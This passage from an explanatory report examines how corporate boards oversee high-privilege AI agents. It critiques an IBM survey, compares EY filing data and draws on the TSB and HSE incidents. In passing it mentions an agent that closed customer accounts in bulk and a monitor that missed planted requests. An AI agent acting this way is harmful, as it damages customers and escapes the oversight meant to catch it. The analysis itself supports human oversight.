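The 80% figure cannot show how often boards hear about AI incidents, because the question combined boards with senior leadership. A faulty chatbot reported to the chief technology officer would count, even if no director heard about it. The survey also counted agent failures, exposed data, bad automated decisions and security breaches together. Since only 35% of the executives said they ran agents in production, at least 45% must have reported an incident at an organisation without agents in production. Much of the survey is about AI in general, and it provides little information about high-privilege agents.

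The 40% figure also needs careful interpretation, and it amounts to about a third of all the organisations in the sample. Nordqvist points out that an unchanged policy does not prove that nothing happened, because a company may have retrained staff or repaired its software. The distributor would have counted as a company that acted if its board had only reworded its AI policy after the lockout, but a company that required an engineer's approval for bulk account closures without changing its policy would not have counted.

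IBM sells AI governance software and consulting, so it benefits from a finding that companies' governance is falling behind. This doesn't imply that the answers are false, but IBM chose the questions and the headline.

Nearly every board in the survey had formal responsibility for AI risk, but respondents did not agree on which executive is accountable for harm caused by an agent. Only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, the most common choice. A board that cannot name the executive responsible for a risk does not know whom to question about it. Gibson also reports that 56% go ahead within agreed risk limits when AI moves faster than their governance, while a third wait until the governance is ready. Going ahead can be sensible if the limits are specific, like those in the previous section, but the survey does not show whether they are.

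Public filings show lower figures than the 98%. The consultancy EY examined the annual shareholder documents of 80 of the largest American companies in 2025 and found that 40% disclosed a board committee with responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. Just under half mentioned AI in describing how the board oversees risk. The two studies covered companies in different regions and were a year apart, and a board may supervise AI without saying so in public. But executives can make a claim in a survey more easily than lawyers can make it in a filing, so the lower figures are probably the safer guide to how many boards have made specific arrangements.

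### A bank and a health service

Few detailed public accounts describe a board supervising a high-privilege agent, but good ones exist for other critical systems. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built. Many of them could not use their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board commissioned to investigate, concluded that the directors had failed to ask the obvious question of why managers proposed a delay of only four months when parts of the project were as much as seven months late. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

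TSB's directors did not need to understand the software to see that the dates did not make sense. The distributor's directors could review plans for their agent in the same way. If managers report that the monitor missed eight of 20 planted requests but plan to give the agent another permission next month, the directors should ask what will improve before then.

Ireland's public health service, the HSE, had a different weakness. Its security warnings reached people who lacked the authority or the wider picture to act on them, much as at OpenAI in June 2026. Attackers got into one of the HSE's computers in March 2021 and set off ransomware across its network on 14 May. PwC's review, which the HSE's board commissioned, found that antivirus software had detected the attackers' tools on that computer on 31 March but was set to record threats without blocking them. On 13 May, the antivirus supplier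 warned the security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and staff restarted some servers. PwC found that no single executive or manager was responsible for cyber security.

To their boards' credit, both organisations published an account of what went wrong. As with the published agent incidents, though, organisations rarely report successes publicly.

### Does board structure reduce incidents?

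The closest evidence comes from cyber security. In a 2016 study of American companies, *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues found that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach than companies without one. This seems to count against board oversight, but the link was weaker for committees that had existed for longer.

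It would be a mistake to conclude that committees cause breaches. Companies may set one up because they already face more attacks, or because they have just suffered one. A committee may also lead a company to look harder for breaches and to disclose them. An example shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose 1,000 companies have a committee and 1,000 do not:

| | With a committee | Without |
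|---|---|---|
| Companies that have an incident | 75 | 100 |
| Share of incidents that the company finds and reports | 80% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 60 | 40 |

In this invented case, the committees prevent a quarter of the incidents, but a researcher would count 50% more incident reports at companies with a committee. The bias can also run the other way if, as with internal audit, well-run companies are more likely to set up committees.

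Serious agent incidents are also rare, which makes it hard to measure whether a board structure prevents them. If 4% of companies had one each year and a board committee halved that rate, a study would need about 1,100 companies with such a committee and 1,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so comparing their boards could not establish which structure is safest. The many case studies of OpenAI in 2026 cannot establish this either, because they describe a single company.

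Researchers could learn more by measuring frequent events that a board can influence directly. They could compare how long confirmed incidents take to reach a director before and after a company adopts a notification rule, or count how many planted faults appear in the reports directors receive. These results would show whether information reaches the board, but not whether directors do anything useful with it. An outsider can judge that only from a record of what directors asked and what management changed.
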